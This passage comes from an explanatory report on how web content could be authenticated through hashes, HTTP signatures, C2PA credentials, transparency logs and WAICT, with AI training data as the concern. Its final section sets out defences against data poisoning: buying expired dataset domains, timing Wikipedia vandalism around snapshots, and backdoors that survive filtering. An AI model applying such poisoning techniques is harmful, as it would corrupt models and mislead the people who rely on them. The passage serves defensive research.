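2. If hashes of different strengths remain, it keeps only the strongest kind.
3. It downloads the script and hashes the bytes it received.
4. If the result equals a hash that it kept, it runs the script. If not, it refuses and reports a network error.

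If the browser doesn't recognize any of the hash algorithms named in a script's integrity attribute, it accepts the script as if the attribute weren't there. This rule keeps old browsers working when developers adopt new algorithms, but it also means that a developer who types "sha348" instead of "sha384" gets no protection. The newspaper can prevent this with a header called Integrity-Policy, which makes the browser block every outside script that lacks a usable hash.

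A hash also permits only one exact version of a file. If the chart company fixes a bug in the script, the chart disappears from the page until the newspaper updates the hash.

W3C's March 2026 draft of Subresource Integrity covers scripts and the page elements that load stylesheets. It lists images and video among the elements that a later revision will probably cover, but not the page's text. Browsers check the loaded files against hashes in the page, and anyone who can edit the page can also edit those hashes. The check does little for Common Crawl's copy of a page, because the crawler saves pages without running their scripts.

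### Digests and signatures in HTTP responses

A server sends each page with headers, which are short lines of information about the response. *Digest Fields* (Polli and Pardue, RFC 9530) defines two headers that can carry a hash of the article. Content-Digest covers the bytes in one message, and Repr-Digest covers the whole file. If the connection drops and the crawler requests the second half of the article separately, it can check each half with Content-Digest and the joined file with Repr-Digest.

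These headers are useful against accidents, such as a faulty cache that cuts off the end of an article. They don't stop an attacker between the server and the crawler, who can remove or replace the digest, as Polli and Pardue warn. The receiver may also ignore the digest.

HTTP Message Signatures, or RFC 9421, can protect the digest. The signature doesn't cover the article directly. Instead, the server hashes the article *b* and signs the hash together with other chosen parts of the response, *c*, and a set of parameters, *t*, which can include the creation time and a label for the key:

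*d* = SHA-256(*b*)

*s* = Sign(private key, (*c*, *d*, *t*))

The crawler hashes the article it received, compares the result with *d*, and checks *s* with the newspaper's public key. A developer can repeat these steps years later if the crawler saved the original response with its headers. This works only if *s* is a digital signature. The standard also permits message authentication codes, which would leave the developer with the same problem as HTTPS.

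The signature protects only what the newspaper chooses to sign. If *c* leaves out the article's address, an attacker could answer a request for Ana's article with a signed article about an older recall. Backman and colleagues also let each application specify how a receiver finds the right public key. If the newspaper keeps its private key on its web server, an intruder who takes over the server can sign a false lot number. The newspaper could reduce this risk by signing articles on a separate computer before they reach the server.

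A compressed page has a different digest from the same page without compression, so a crawler that saves only the decompressed text can't easily check the digest again. It would have to keep the bytes the server sent.

Some AI companies already use message signatures in the opposite direction. Their agents sign requests so that a website can tell whose software is visiting, but these signatures provide no evidence about the page the website sends back.

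### Why browser makers disagreed about signed exchanges

The Signed HTTP Exchanges format, which Google's engineers proposed, lets any server deliver a page that its publisher has signed. A newspaper, for example, puts an article, its address and the response headers into one package and signs it with a key whose certificate names the newspaper's domain. Chrome, which began supporting the format in 2019, checks the signature and shows the newspaper's address, even if the package came from Google.

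Google wanted its search engine to load an article before the user clicked it, without revealing the user's search to the newspaper. The format could also let people share pages offline. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the proposal as harmful, and Apple didn't adopt the format in Safari either.

Mozilla objected partly because browsers had always connected to the site in the address bar, and it wanted to keep that rule. Critics also feared that large companies such as Google would gain power over publishers. A search engine could favor sites that supplied packages and then deliver more of the web from its own servers.

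Another concern was old content. If Ana learns that the real lot number is 4417, her newspaper can correct its site immediately, but it can't recall signed packages that other servers already hold. The format therefore limits each signature to seven days. A dangerous error can still circulate for that long, and the signature will have expired if developers use the page for training months after crawling it.

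An expired signature is still mathematically valid, so a saved package could be evidence of what the newspaper had signed. The developer would need proof that the package existed before the signature expired, because someone who stole the key later could create a package with an old date. Signed exchanges came closest of the whole-page standards to giving developers what they need, but publishers had little reason to produce them for readers whose browsers couldn't use them.

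### How Content Credentials work

The photograph of the bottles can carry its own signed record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for these records, which are called Content Credentials. C2PA drew on earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and had more than 300 members by September 2025. Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which works with two of its professional cameras.

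In C2PA (2025), the record, or "manifest", has three parts. The assertions are statements about the picture, the claim links them to the signer, and a digital signature protects the whole manifest. Every manifest must have one assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another that contains a hash of the file. The coalition calls this hash the "hard binding" because it stops anyone from attaching the manifest to a different picture.

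When the newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph, the editing software adds a new manifest that records the crop, lists the original photograph as an "ingredient", and stores the result of checking the original's manifest. If the editor combines two photographs, the software can list both, and an image generator can list the user's prompt. These manifests form the picture's edit history.

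A reader's checking program, called a validator, can then do the following:

1. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding.
2. It checks the signature with the public key in the signer's certificate.
3. It follows a chain of certificates from the signer to a certificate authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.
4. If a trusted timestamp is present, it checks that the certificate was valid at that time.

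If every check succeeds, the reader knows that the picture and its listed history haven't changed since they were signed, except possibly in bytes the hash leaves out. C2PA states that it doesn't judge whether the history is true. A photographer could arrange bottles with fake labels, and the camera would still sign the picture correctly. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that checking a signature can't reveal an event nobody recorded, such as an edit in a program that doesn't support the standard.

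The certificate may not identify the photographer either. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for every picture so that nobody can link two pictures to the same signer (Paquin, 2026, *Privacy for C2PA signers*). This protects a witness who photographs police violence, but it also prevents the witness from using those signatures to build a reputation.

### What happens when platforms remove the record

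Someone who sees the photograph on social media probably can't check it. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload methods remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that, as of April 2026, images on Instagram and X reached viewers without verifiable provenance even if the photographer had signed them.

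A missing manifest is weak evidence about whether a picture is authentic. A forger can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, and the result looks like millions of authentic pictures that lost theirs during an upload.

C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the manifest online and embed an identifying number in the picture as an invisible watermark. A validator reads the number and looks up the manifest. If the watermark is missing too, a program can search for similar-looking pictures, but these matches are inexact, so C2PA recommends that a person review them.

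Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, also recommend combining signed records with watermarks. They work at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, so their warnings about its limits deserve some weight. They write that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence results, and that trustworthy records require protected hardware inside the device. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make a genuine picture look artificial or an artificial one look genuine.

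### Nikon's camera signs a fake

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025, as part of a service aimed mainly at news organizations and other users who need trustworthy pictures. Within days, photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken.

He used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he loaded the memory card with a file from a camera that lacked the signing feature, then had the Z6III combine it with a black frame, which added nothing visible. The camera signed the result as its own photograph. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane.

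Horshack got the camera to sign a file from outside without stealing the key or breaking the cryptography. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the camera treated the file as trusted data without a procedure that could reject it.

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Later that month it told customers that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign pictures as long as they didn't connect to Nikon's online service. Honest photographers were affected too, because Nikon said that their existing credentials could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

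Nikon withdrew the certificate in November 2025, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). This couldn't make validators reject the fake pictures, because the available tools didn't check for withdrawn certificates by default. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither showed the user that Nikon had withdrawn the certificate.

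To protect privacy, C2PA made it optional for validators to check whether a certificate has been withdrawn. The specification permits this check only if the validator queries an online service about the particular certificate, which could reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski's team recommends that validators download a complete list of withdrawn certificates instead, but the specification forbids such lists.

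C2PA also recommends storing proof in the manifest that the certificate was valid when the camera signed. That wouldn't have helped here, because the flaw existed from the day the service started, and fake pictures signed before Nikon withdrew the certificate could have included the same proof.

### Other weaknesses in the specification

Golaszewski and colleagues also analyzed C2PA's main protocols mathematically. They found that the camera's signature doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature.

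They found a further problem in the hard binding, which covers only part of the file:

*h* = H(file − excluded bytes)

C2PA has to leave some bytes out of the hash, because the manifest containing the hash is stored inside the file, and a file can't practically contain its own hash. C2PA also lets manufacturers exclude other data. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the location so that people can remove it for privacy. Researchers put a false location into one of the phone's pictures, and a validator that C2PA had listed as conforming displayed that location without a warning.

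Records can also fail validation without an attack. A picture from a pilot program by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A timestamp can keep a manifest valid after its certificate expires, but only if someone adds it before then.

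The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Their preprint gives good reasons for caution about dates, locations and withdrawn certificates. But none of their four published examples shows an undetected change to the visible content of a properly signed photograph. If the picture of the bottles keeps its manifest, the hash would still expose an edit to the lot number on the label.

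Some of the problems may be temporary. Version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 5 (C2PA, 2026), adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. C2PA also certifies products and now records a device's level of security in its certificate. However, the researchers say that the certification program relies largely on companies' reports about themselves, and that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

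### Support for text and web pages

Ana's article is harder to protect than the photograph. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that C2PA could cover text only in formats with room for a manifest, such as Office documents and PDFs. For other text, C2PA recommended storing the manifest separately, and the server could point to it in a header.

Version 2.4 also defines ways to put a manifest into the text itself. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a free software library, supports them:

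| Type of text | Where the manifest goes |
|---|---|
| Web page (HTML) | In a script or link element |
| Markdown, source code and similar formats | In a marked block inside a comment or at the top of the file |
| Plain text | In invisible characters that survive copying and pasting |

A newspaper could therefore sign Ana's article in late 2026, but the existence of a library is not evidence that newspapers sign their articles. Most articles will probably reach a developer without a manifest.

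The manifest would also be hard to preserve in a training pipeline. The software that extracts text from a page discards scripts and comments, along with any manifest they contain. A manifest encoded in invisible characters might get through, but developers have a good reason to delete such characters, since attackers can use them to hide instructions. Even if the manifest is preserved, its hash won't match the extracted text, so the developer would have to check the signature before extraction.

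### What a digest in a crawl file shows

Common Crawl and other web archives store pages in WARC files, a standard format that can hold the server's response, the address, the date and a digest of the page. The crawler computes this digest itself after it receives the page. Common Crawl uses SHA-1, an older hash function.

If a developer hashes the stored article and gets the same digest, the copy probably hasn't suffered accidental damage since the crawl. Archives also use digests to save space. If a page has the same digest in March and April, it hasn't changed, and the archive can store it once.

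The digest in a WARC file isn't evidence that the newspaper published the article, because the crawl's operator could have written the article. Anyone who can rewrite the file can also replace the digest, so a developer can rule out later changes only by comparing the digest with a copy that someone else saved at the time of the crawl.

SHA-1 adds a smaller risk. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest publisher might prepare two versions of a page with the same hash and later claim that the crawler had saved the other one. An outsider who wanted to replace Ana's article would have to find a second page that matches its hash, and nobody has publicly shown how to do that.

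Matching copies in two independent archives are better evidence than a single copy. If both archives received the same article on the same day, neither operator probably invented it. But news pages often contain advertisements, dates and links that change with every visit, so the copies' digests may differ even when the article is the same.

### The standards compared

In the table, "unaltered at the source" means that a reader could detect a change made by an intruder on the server that stores the content. "Known author" means whoever the standard identifies, usually a domain, a company or a device. Identifying Ana would require a key that readers can link to her, perhaps through a decentralized identifier that she controls.

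A valid signature also doesn't show that other people received the same article. The newspaper's server could sign "4471" for readers and "4417" for crawlers, and both signatures would be valid. People have to compare what they received to discover this, and transparency logs are designed to let them do so.

| Standard | Unaltered in transit | Unaltered at the source | Known author | Same for every reader | Checkable years later |
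|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Yes, for one connection | No | Domain | No | No |
| Subresource Integrity | Yes, for scripts and stylesheets | Yes for another company's script, no for the page | No | Only if every reader's page has the same hash | Yes, with saved copies of the page and the script |
| HTTP Digest Fields alone | Detects accidents only | No | No | No | Detects accidents only |
| HTTP Digest Fields with a digital signature | Yes | Only if the private key is not on the server | Owner of the key | No | Yes, with the original response, the public key and proof of the date |
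| Signed HTTP Exchanges | Yes | Only if the private key is not on the server | Domain | No | Browsers reject the signature after seven days |
| C2PA Content Credentials | Yes, except for excluded bytes | Yes, for changes after signing | Signer, often a company or device | No | Sometimes, with a timestamp and an intact manifest |
| Digest in a crawl file | No | No | No | No | Detects accidents since the crawl, or any change if someone else kept the digest |

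## What would a full integrity guarantee for web content require?

Nobody has built a system that fully guarantees the integrity of web pages, but most of the parts exist. Browsers already rely on public logs to expose false website certificates, and similar logs could show whether a newspaper had changed an article or sent different versions to different readers. Deciding which parts of a page belong to the article is harder, as is getting millions of publishers to take part. Even a complete system wouldn't show whether an article was true.

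Suppose that, years from now, a developer wants to establish what Ana Ruiz's newspaper published about the recall of amoxicillin lot 4471. The table lists seven things the developer would need.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A publisher identity that outlasts the domain name | The newspaper closes, and a stranger buys its domain name and publishes under it |
| A signature over the article itself | The delivery network or the crawler's operator changes the lot number |
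| A trusted time | Someone steals the newspaper's key in 2029 and signs an article dated 2026 |
| Proof that all readers got the same version | The server sends "4471" to people and "4417" to crawlers |
| A record of corrections and withdrawals | The newspaper retracts the article, but signed copies still circulate |
| A way to notice omissions | Someone who passes on the newspaper's articles leaves out the correction |
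| Recovery from a stolen key | A thief goes on signing articles in the newspaper's name |

### Identity, signature and time

The newspaper can stop depending on its domain name by creating a separate identifier and publishing its public keys under that identifier. A stranger who later buys the domain won't have the private keys, so software can tell that the new articles come from someone else. The newspaper should sign each article, together with a version number, before the article reaches the web server.

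A date inside the article proves little, because anyone with the key can write any date. A separate timestamping service can sign the article's hash together with the current time, which shows that the article existed by then. To show that the article isn't older than that, the newspaper can include a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the latest hash from a busy public log. If the log published its hash at time *t*₁ and the service signed at *t*₂, the newspaper signed the article at some time *t* with

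*t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂

### How a Merkle tree summarizes a list

To find out whether they received the same version, readers need a way to compare what they have without sending each other every article. A transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to, provides one. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define exactly. Suppose the log contains four articles, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The operator hashes each article, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

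*h*(*a*) = H(0, *a*), and the same for *b*, *c* and *d*

*h*(*ab*) = H(1, *h*(*a*), *h*(*b*)) and *h*(*cd*) = H(1, *h*(*c*), *h*(*d*))

root = H(1, *h*(*ab*), *h*(*cd*))

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an article. Changing one letter of any article changes the root, so two readers with the same root have the same list, however long it is.

If Ana's article is *c*, the operator can prove that the log contains it by sending a reader an inclusion proof, which consists of *h*(*d*) and *h*(*ab*). The reader hashes the article, combines the result with *h*(*d*) to get *h*(*cd*), combines that with *h*(*ab*), and checks that the final hash equals the root.

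A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. When the log grows from four articles to eight, the old root becomes the hash of the new tree's left half. The operator sends the hash of the right half, and the reader checks that hashing the old root with it produces the new root. If it does, the first four articles haven't changed.

These proofs stay small even for a log the size of a large web crawl. For 2^31 pages, or about 2.1 billion, the page hashes take

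2^31 × 32 bytes ≈ 69 GB

and storing the rest of the tree roughly doubles that. An inclusion proof needs one hash for each of the tree's 31 levels below the root:

31 × 32 = 992 bytes

In a simple hash chain, each new hash covers the previous hash and the next entry, so proving that the first page is in the list would require sending all the later page hashes, or nearly 69 GB.

The pages themselves need far more space. At 100 kilobytes each, 2^31 pages would fill about 215 terabytes. A log could store hashes instead of pages, but a hash is useful to a developer only if someone has kept the page.

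### Certificate Transparency

In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack helped to motivate Certificate Transparency, which now works like this:

1. A certificate authority sends a preliminary version of each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours.
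3. The authority puts the promises into the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs.
5. Monitors, which are programs that read the logs, look for certificates that a domain's owner never requested.

The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to use one secretly. On September 14, 2015, a Symantec brand issued a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested, and Google found it in the logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec then disclosed 23 unauthorized test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates with a few minutes' work in the logs. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458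 certificates for domains that nobody had ever registered. In response, Google required Symantec to support Certificate Transparency for all its new certificates.

More recently, between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve false certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up domain names. Outsiders noticed them in the logs and reported them in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first one was issued. Cloudflare sells this kind of monitoring, but it admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it had failed to monitor its own address properly. Its system didn't give alerts for numerical addresses, and the company hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they produced too many false alarms. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

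Monitoring works because a domain's owner knows which certificates she requested. A newspaper also knows which articles it published, so it could spot a forgery under its name in a log of articles, as long as it kept checking the log.

### When the log's operator cheats

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, showing one to readers and the other to the newspaper. Both get valid proofs and discover the difference only if they compare roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that people have to treat each log as a trusted third party. An operator can also sign a promise to add an entry and never add it.

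Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used a program that checks security proofs to determine when the system can identify who is responsible for a false certificate. Basic Certificate Transparency can do so only if the logs are honest. Chrome adds a check in which users who opt in upload a random sample of the certificates and promises they have received, and Google looks for them in the logs. Treitz proved that with this check the logs don't need to be honest, provided the monitor that does the checking is honest. Google also learns from the uploads some of the websites those users visited.

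Independent witnesses are another remedy. Each witness stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If readers accept only roots signed by several witnesses, the operator would need the witnesses' help to show two different histories.

### Corrections, omissions and stolen keys

If Ana learns that the real lot number is 4417, the newspaper adds a second log entry that refers to the first. The first entry stays in the log, so a developer can later see what readers were told and for how long. The original article's signature is still valid, so software has to check for a newer entry before it relies on an old one. Short expiry dates on proofs would force this check.

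Numbered entries make gaps visible. If the log lists 48 entries for the newspaper and a crawler's copy has all but number 47, the developer knows an entry is missing. Certificate monitors often lack this assurance. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, notes that monitors can't guarantee they have fetched a complete set of certificates, so a fraudulent one may go unnoticed in a log. Numbering can't reveal that the newspaper decided not to report a recall.

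To prepare for a stolen key, the newspaper can generate its next pair of keys in advance, keep them offline, and publish only the hash of the next public key. A thief who steals the current key can sign articles but can't switch the identity to a key of his own, because that key won't match the hash. When the newspaper notices the theft, it switches to the next pair and logs the date. Developers can keep trusting articles that were logged before the theft. If nobody knows when the theft happened, they have to treat everything logged since the key was last known to be safe as doubtful.

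### Which bytes are the page?

All of this assumes that the newspaper has a definite article to sign, but a web server usually builds each page at the moment someone asks for it. The page may include the reader's name, local weather, a list of popular stories and several advertisements. If it has ten advertising slots and each can hold any of five advertisements, there are

5^10 = 9,765,625

versions of the page, all with the same article but with different hashes.

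Rosenberg points out in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* that logging every version of a site would be worthless if the site produced 100,000 at every update, since an auditor would have to read them all to find the one that targeted a particular user. He thinks eight versions at a time would be manageable. Hashes of personal pages can also leak information. If a patient's page names one of 500 possible drugs, anyone who knows the rest of the page can hash all 500 possibilities and see which hash is in the log.

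The newspaper could instead sign a file containing only the headline, author, date and text, in a fixed format. A developer could train on that file directly, which would avoid the mismatch between a signed page and the text that software extracts from it. But someone has to decide what belongs in the file. If it leaves out captions, an intruder can put a false lot number under the photograph without invalidating the signature. If it includes readers' comments, the newspaper has to sign a new version every few minutes, including statements by strangers.

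### What existing proposals provide

Schneier and Ottenheimer write that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist, and list decentralized identifiers, verifiable credentials and Solid among the open protocols to start from. The parts do exist, but none of these three provides a shared history of what a publisher said.

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a name that leads to a file of public keys. How durable it is depends on the type. A "did:web" identifier stores the file on a website, so whoever buys the domain name takes over the identity. A "did:key" identifier is made from the public key, so it survives a domain sale, but its owner can't replace a stolen key. The social network Bluesky uses a third type, "did:plc", which keeps a public history of key changes and gives the holder of a recovery key 72 hours to undo a change. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) approved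 the DID standard in 2022 over objections from Apple, Google and Mozilla, partly because the standard left the types for others to define.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone. A press association could issue one stating that a certain DID belongs to Ana's newspaper. Some credentials let a reporter prove that she has press accreditation without revealing her name. Readers still have to decide whether they trust the association.

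Solid's personal data stores, called "pods", have access rules that could prevent unauthorized edits to the newspaper's own copy, but those rules don't help a developer who gets the article from a crawler.

With content addressing, the address of a file is its hash. Anyone can host a copy, and readers can detect a wrong file by hashing it and comparing the result with the address, so an article can stay available after its publisher's website shuts down. But correcting an article changes its hash and so its address, and links to the old address still lead to the uncorrected version. Readers need a separate, signed record of which address is current.

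Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT) comes closest to a complete system. Engineers from Mozilla, Cloudflare, Meta and other organizations are designing it for sites such as encrypted messengers, where a dishonest server could send one user altered code that leaks her messages. Meißner, Kargl and Erb (2021), in *WAIT*, had proposed a similar approach. In the design that Rosenberg describes, it works as follows:

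1. A site lists the hashes of its files in a "manifest".
2. It adds the hash of each new manifest to its own hash chain.
3. A transparency service keeps the latest chain hash for every participating site in one tree, arranged by domain name.
4. Witnesses check that nobody has rewritten a site's history, then sign the root.
5. The browser receives the manifest, the proofs and the signatures along with the page, and refuses files that break the site's policy.

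At 256 bytes per site, the entries for 100 million domains would take about 26 GB. Browsers would also carry a list of participating sites, so that an intruder couldn't avoid the checks by withholding the proofs. A site can leave, but its departure goes on record, and browsers could wait 24 hours before accepting it. A site that has lost its keys can use this procedure to start again. Anyone who buys the domain can do the same, because WAICT identifies domains, not publishers. The record would still show the break.

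WAICT doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same version. If witnesses' signatures are valid for a week, as in Rosenberg's example, a server can send each reader any version from that week. WAICT also concentrates on code. A manifest can include ordinary pages, but a site that loads its articles as data could keep them out of the log. In November 2025, W3C recorded an open question about how WAICT should treat browser plugins that change a page after it loads.

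| Proposal | Status in 2026 | Requirements it can help meet | What it lacks for Ana's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized identifiers | W3C standard since 2022 | Durable identity and key recovery, for some types | A signature on the article and a log |
| Verifiable credentials | W3C standard, version 2.0 since 2025 | Durable identity, by linking a key to a publisher | A history of articles |
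| Solid | Available, and a W3C group is working on a related standard | None directly | Evidence for anyone outside the pod |
| Content addressing | In public use, for example in IPFS | Detecting changes to the content | An author and a way to find corrections |
| WAICT | Draft specifications and an early prototype in Firefox's test version | Time, history, omissions, key recovery and, roughly, one version for all | Coverage of articles and an identity separate from the domain |

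The Firefox prototype is off by default, and Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* calls it "a work in progress, not a finished solution". There is little sign that news publishers use any of these systems to sign their articles for crawlers.

### Would signing end anonymity?

The requirements above call for a key that stays the same, but its owner can use a pseudonym instead of a legal name. This matters for dissidents, who may decide not to write if they have to attach a government-approved name to every page. A pseudonym still carries a risk, because the key links everything its owner has signed, and one careless post could reveal who wrote all the others. A dissident could use a new key for each post, but then she couldn't build a reputation.

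The more serious danger is that signing may become compulsory in practice. If search engines and AI developers favored signed pages, an anonymous whistleblower could still publish without a signature, but fewer people would find the page.

Readers' privacy is also a concern, because software that looks up an article in a log reveals what someone is reading. WAICT avoids this by having the site send the proofs with the page. For certificates, *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for browsers to audit a log without revealing the user's browsing.

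### Who would control the system?

An organization that certifies publishers can refuse a publisher, and a government can press it to refuse. A public log exposes false certificates, but it doesn't help a publisher that can't get a real one. A refusal does less harm if several organizations in different countries issue certificates.

The logs are another point of control. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that five organizations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, and that an authority can't issue a certificate if too few logs respond. If newspapers also needed a response from the logs before publishing, unresponsive logs could stop them from publishing during an emergency. A newspaper should be able to publish first and add the proof later, even though this gives an attacker a short period in which readers can't check an article.

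WAICT's designers reject app stores as "too centralizing", yet their system would depend on a few transparency services that browser makers trust. Zoltu (2026), a developer who commented on the proposal, objected that users would still have to trust a remote third party. Witnesses reduce the need for that trust but don't remove it, because they are also third parties and the browser maker chooses which ones to accept.

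### Can small publishers take part?

The older logs run by Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, cost nearly a million dollars a year, according to Aas (2025) in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. A newer design stores the tree as ordinary files instead of in a database, and Ristić reports that one such log costs about $10,000 a year. However, a log of articles would have to last as long as people rely on the articles, whereas certificate logs shut down once all their certificates have expired.

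A small publisher would have to protect its keys and watch for forgeries, though it wouldn't run a log itself. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) explains that domain owners who want to detect false certificates quickly have to download the logs continuously, so many pay a company to do the monitoring. WAICT would make monitoring easier because a site's owner could check a single entry to see whether anything had changed. Website hosts could also sign and monitor for their customers, much as Let's Encrypt simplified HTTPS by making certificates free and automatic. However, an intruder at a website host could then sign for all its customers.

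Authors can't go back and sign all of the old web, because many have died or forgotten their passwords. A rule that favored signed text would therefore exclude reliable old pages along with the spam.

### Signed falsehoods

The Pravda network could sign all its articles with valid signatures. Thomas Germain could have signed his page about hot dogs, and his real job at the BBC might have made the invented contest more convincing. Readers may also take a "verified" label to mean that someone has checked the facts.

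A signature makes some lies riskier. A publisher who signed a false lot number can't later deny it or quietly change the text, and software can find everything else that the same key signed. This matters to a newspaper with a reputation to protect, but much less to a spammer, who can create a thousand new keys in a second.

### Where could accuracy come from?

The most direct use for a durable identity is building a reputation. If fact-checkers pick 100 of a newspaper's articles at random and find no errors, readers have some reason to trust the next one. But this evidence is limited, because a newspaper with errors in 3% of its articles would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A good record on politics is also weak evidence of accuracy on drug recalls, and an owner can build a reputation honestly and then sell the identity.

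Schneier recommends using varied sources and checking them against each other. If three newspapers each get a lot number wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If two of the newspapers copied the third, the figure is still 10%. Signatures show that three keys signed the story, but one person may own all three, or the newspapers may all have relied on the same press release. Trusted timestamps help a little by showing who published first. A better check on Ana's article would be the manufacturer's recall notice or a call to a pharmacist who has the bottles.

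Editors make such judgments, but they can't make them for the whole web. At ten minutes a page and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 179,000 years to review 2^31 pages. Review is practical for a limited set of pages where mistakes are dangerous, such as those about medicines. A drug regulator could check Ana's article against its own records and sign a statement that contains the article's hash, so anyone who finds a copy can see who reviewed that exact version. If the regulator later discovers that the lot number was wrong, it can log a withdrawal of its statement.

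## What can AI developers do when sources cannot be guaranteed?

Developers who train on unsigned web pages can still make attacks harder and prepare to repair a model that has learned something harmful. Hashes and delays stop some attacks during data collection, and researchers have measured their drawbacks. Measures taken later are less certain to work. Filters missed most of the poisoned examples in a 2026 test, and no check on a finished model guarantees that it has no backdoor.

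### Checking pictures against their hashes

A dataset that lists web addresses instead of pictures is open to anyone who buys an expired address. Carlini and colleagues recommend that the dataset's maintainer hash each picture when first collecting it and publish the hash *h* next to the address. A developer who later downloads a picture *x*′ keeps it only if

H(*x*′) = *h*

The address's new owner can't feasibly make a different picture with the same hash, so the check stops this attack as long as the maintainer computed the hash before the address changed owners.

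Checking pictures against their original hashes also discards many harmless ones. The researchers had the original 3.3 million pictures of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018, and tried to download them again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. Websites resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and any of these changes produces a new hash. A developer who required matching hashes would lose 1.8 million of the 2.9 million available pictures (62%), probably almost all of them harmless.

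A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar values, so a resized copy can still match the original. A simple version shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is brighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. Resizing the picture changes few or none of them. But an attacker can exploit this tolerance by adjusting the pixels of a different picture until its bits match those of the original. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would keep more of the data but wouldn't meaningfully prevent poisoning.

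A developer can at least keep a copy of its first download, so that it doesn't have to trust the same addresses again when it trains its next model.

### Randomizing or delaying a snapshot

An attacker can get a bad Wikipedia edit into a snapshot by making it just before the snapshot program copies the article. If the program copied the articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker wouldn't know when to strike. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. A bad edit gets into the snapshot only if the program happens to copy the article during those 2.5 hours:

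2.5 / 24 ≈ 10.4%

The remaining 89.6% of articles would be safe (the paper gives 89.5%). Copying English Wikipedia already took nearly a day when the team studied it, so copying the articles in random order would add little burden.

This calculation assumes one edit per article. An attacker who used new accounts to restore the edit each time an editor removed it could keep it in place for most of the day. The team thought an attacker could corrupt 6.5% of articles under the old, predictable order. That is lower than the 10.4% for random order, but the two figures rest on different assumptions, so comparing them doesn't show how much random order would help against a real attacker. The 6.5% is a cautious estimate, and the 2.5-hour average behind the 10.4% includes some edits that lasted a very long time.

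Wikimedia could protect its snapshots more reliably by copying an article, waiting a day, and then applying any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, editors reversed about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that survives in the snapshot would fall from 50% to 10%. The snapshot would be a day older, which hardly matters for a model that takes months to train. The delay helps less in languages with few editors, and not at all if the false statement is too subtle for any editor to notice.

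### Filtering and weighting web pages

Most web pages have no trusted earlier copy to compare them with and no editor who reverses bad changes, so developers have to judge the text itself.

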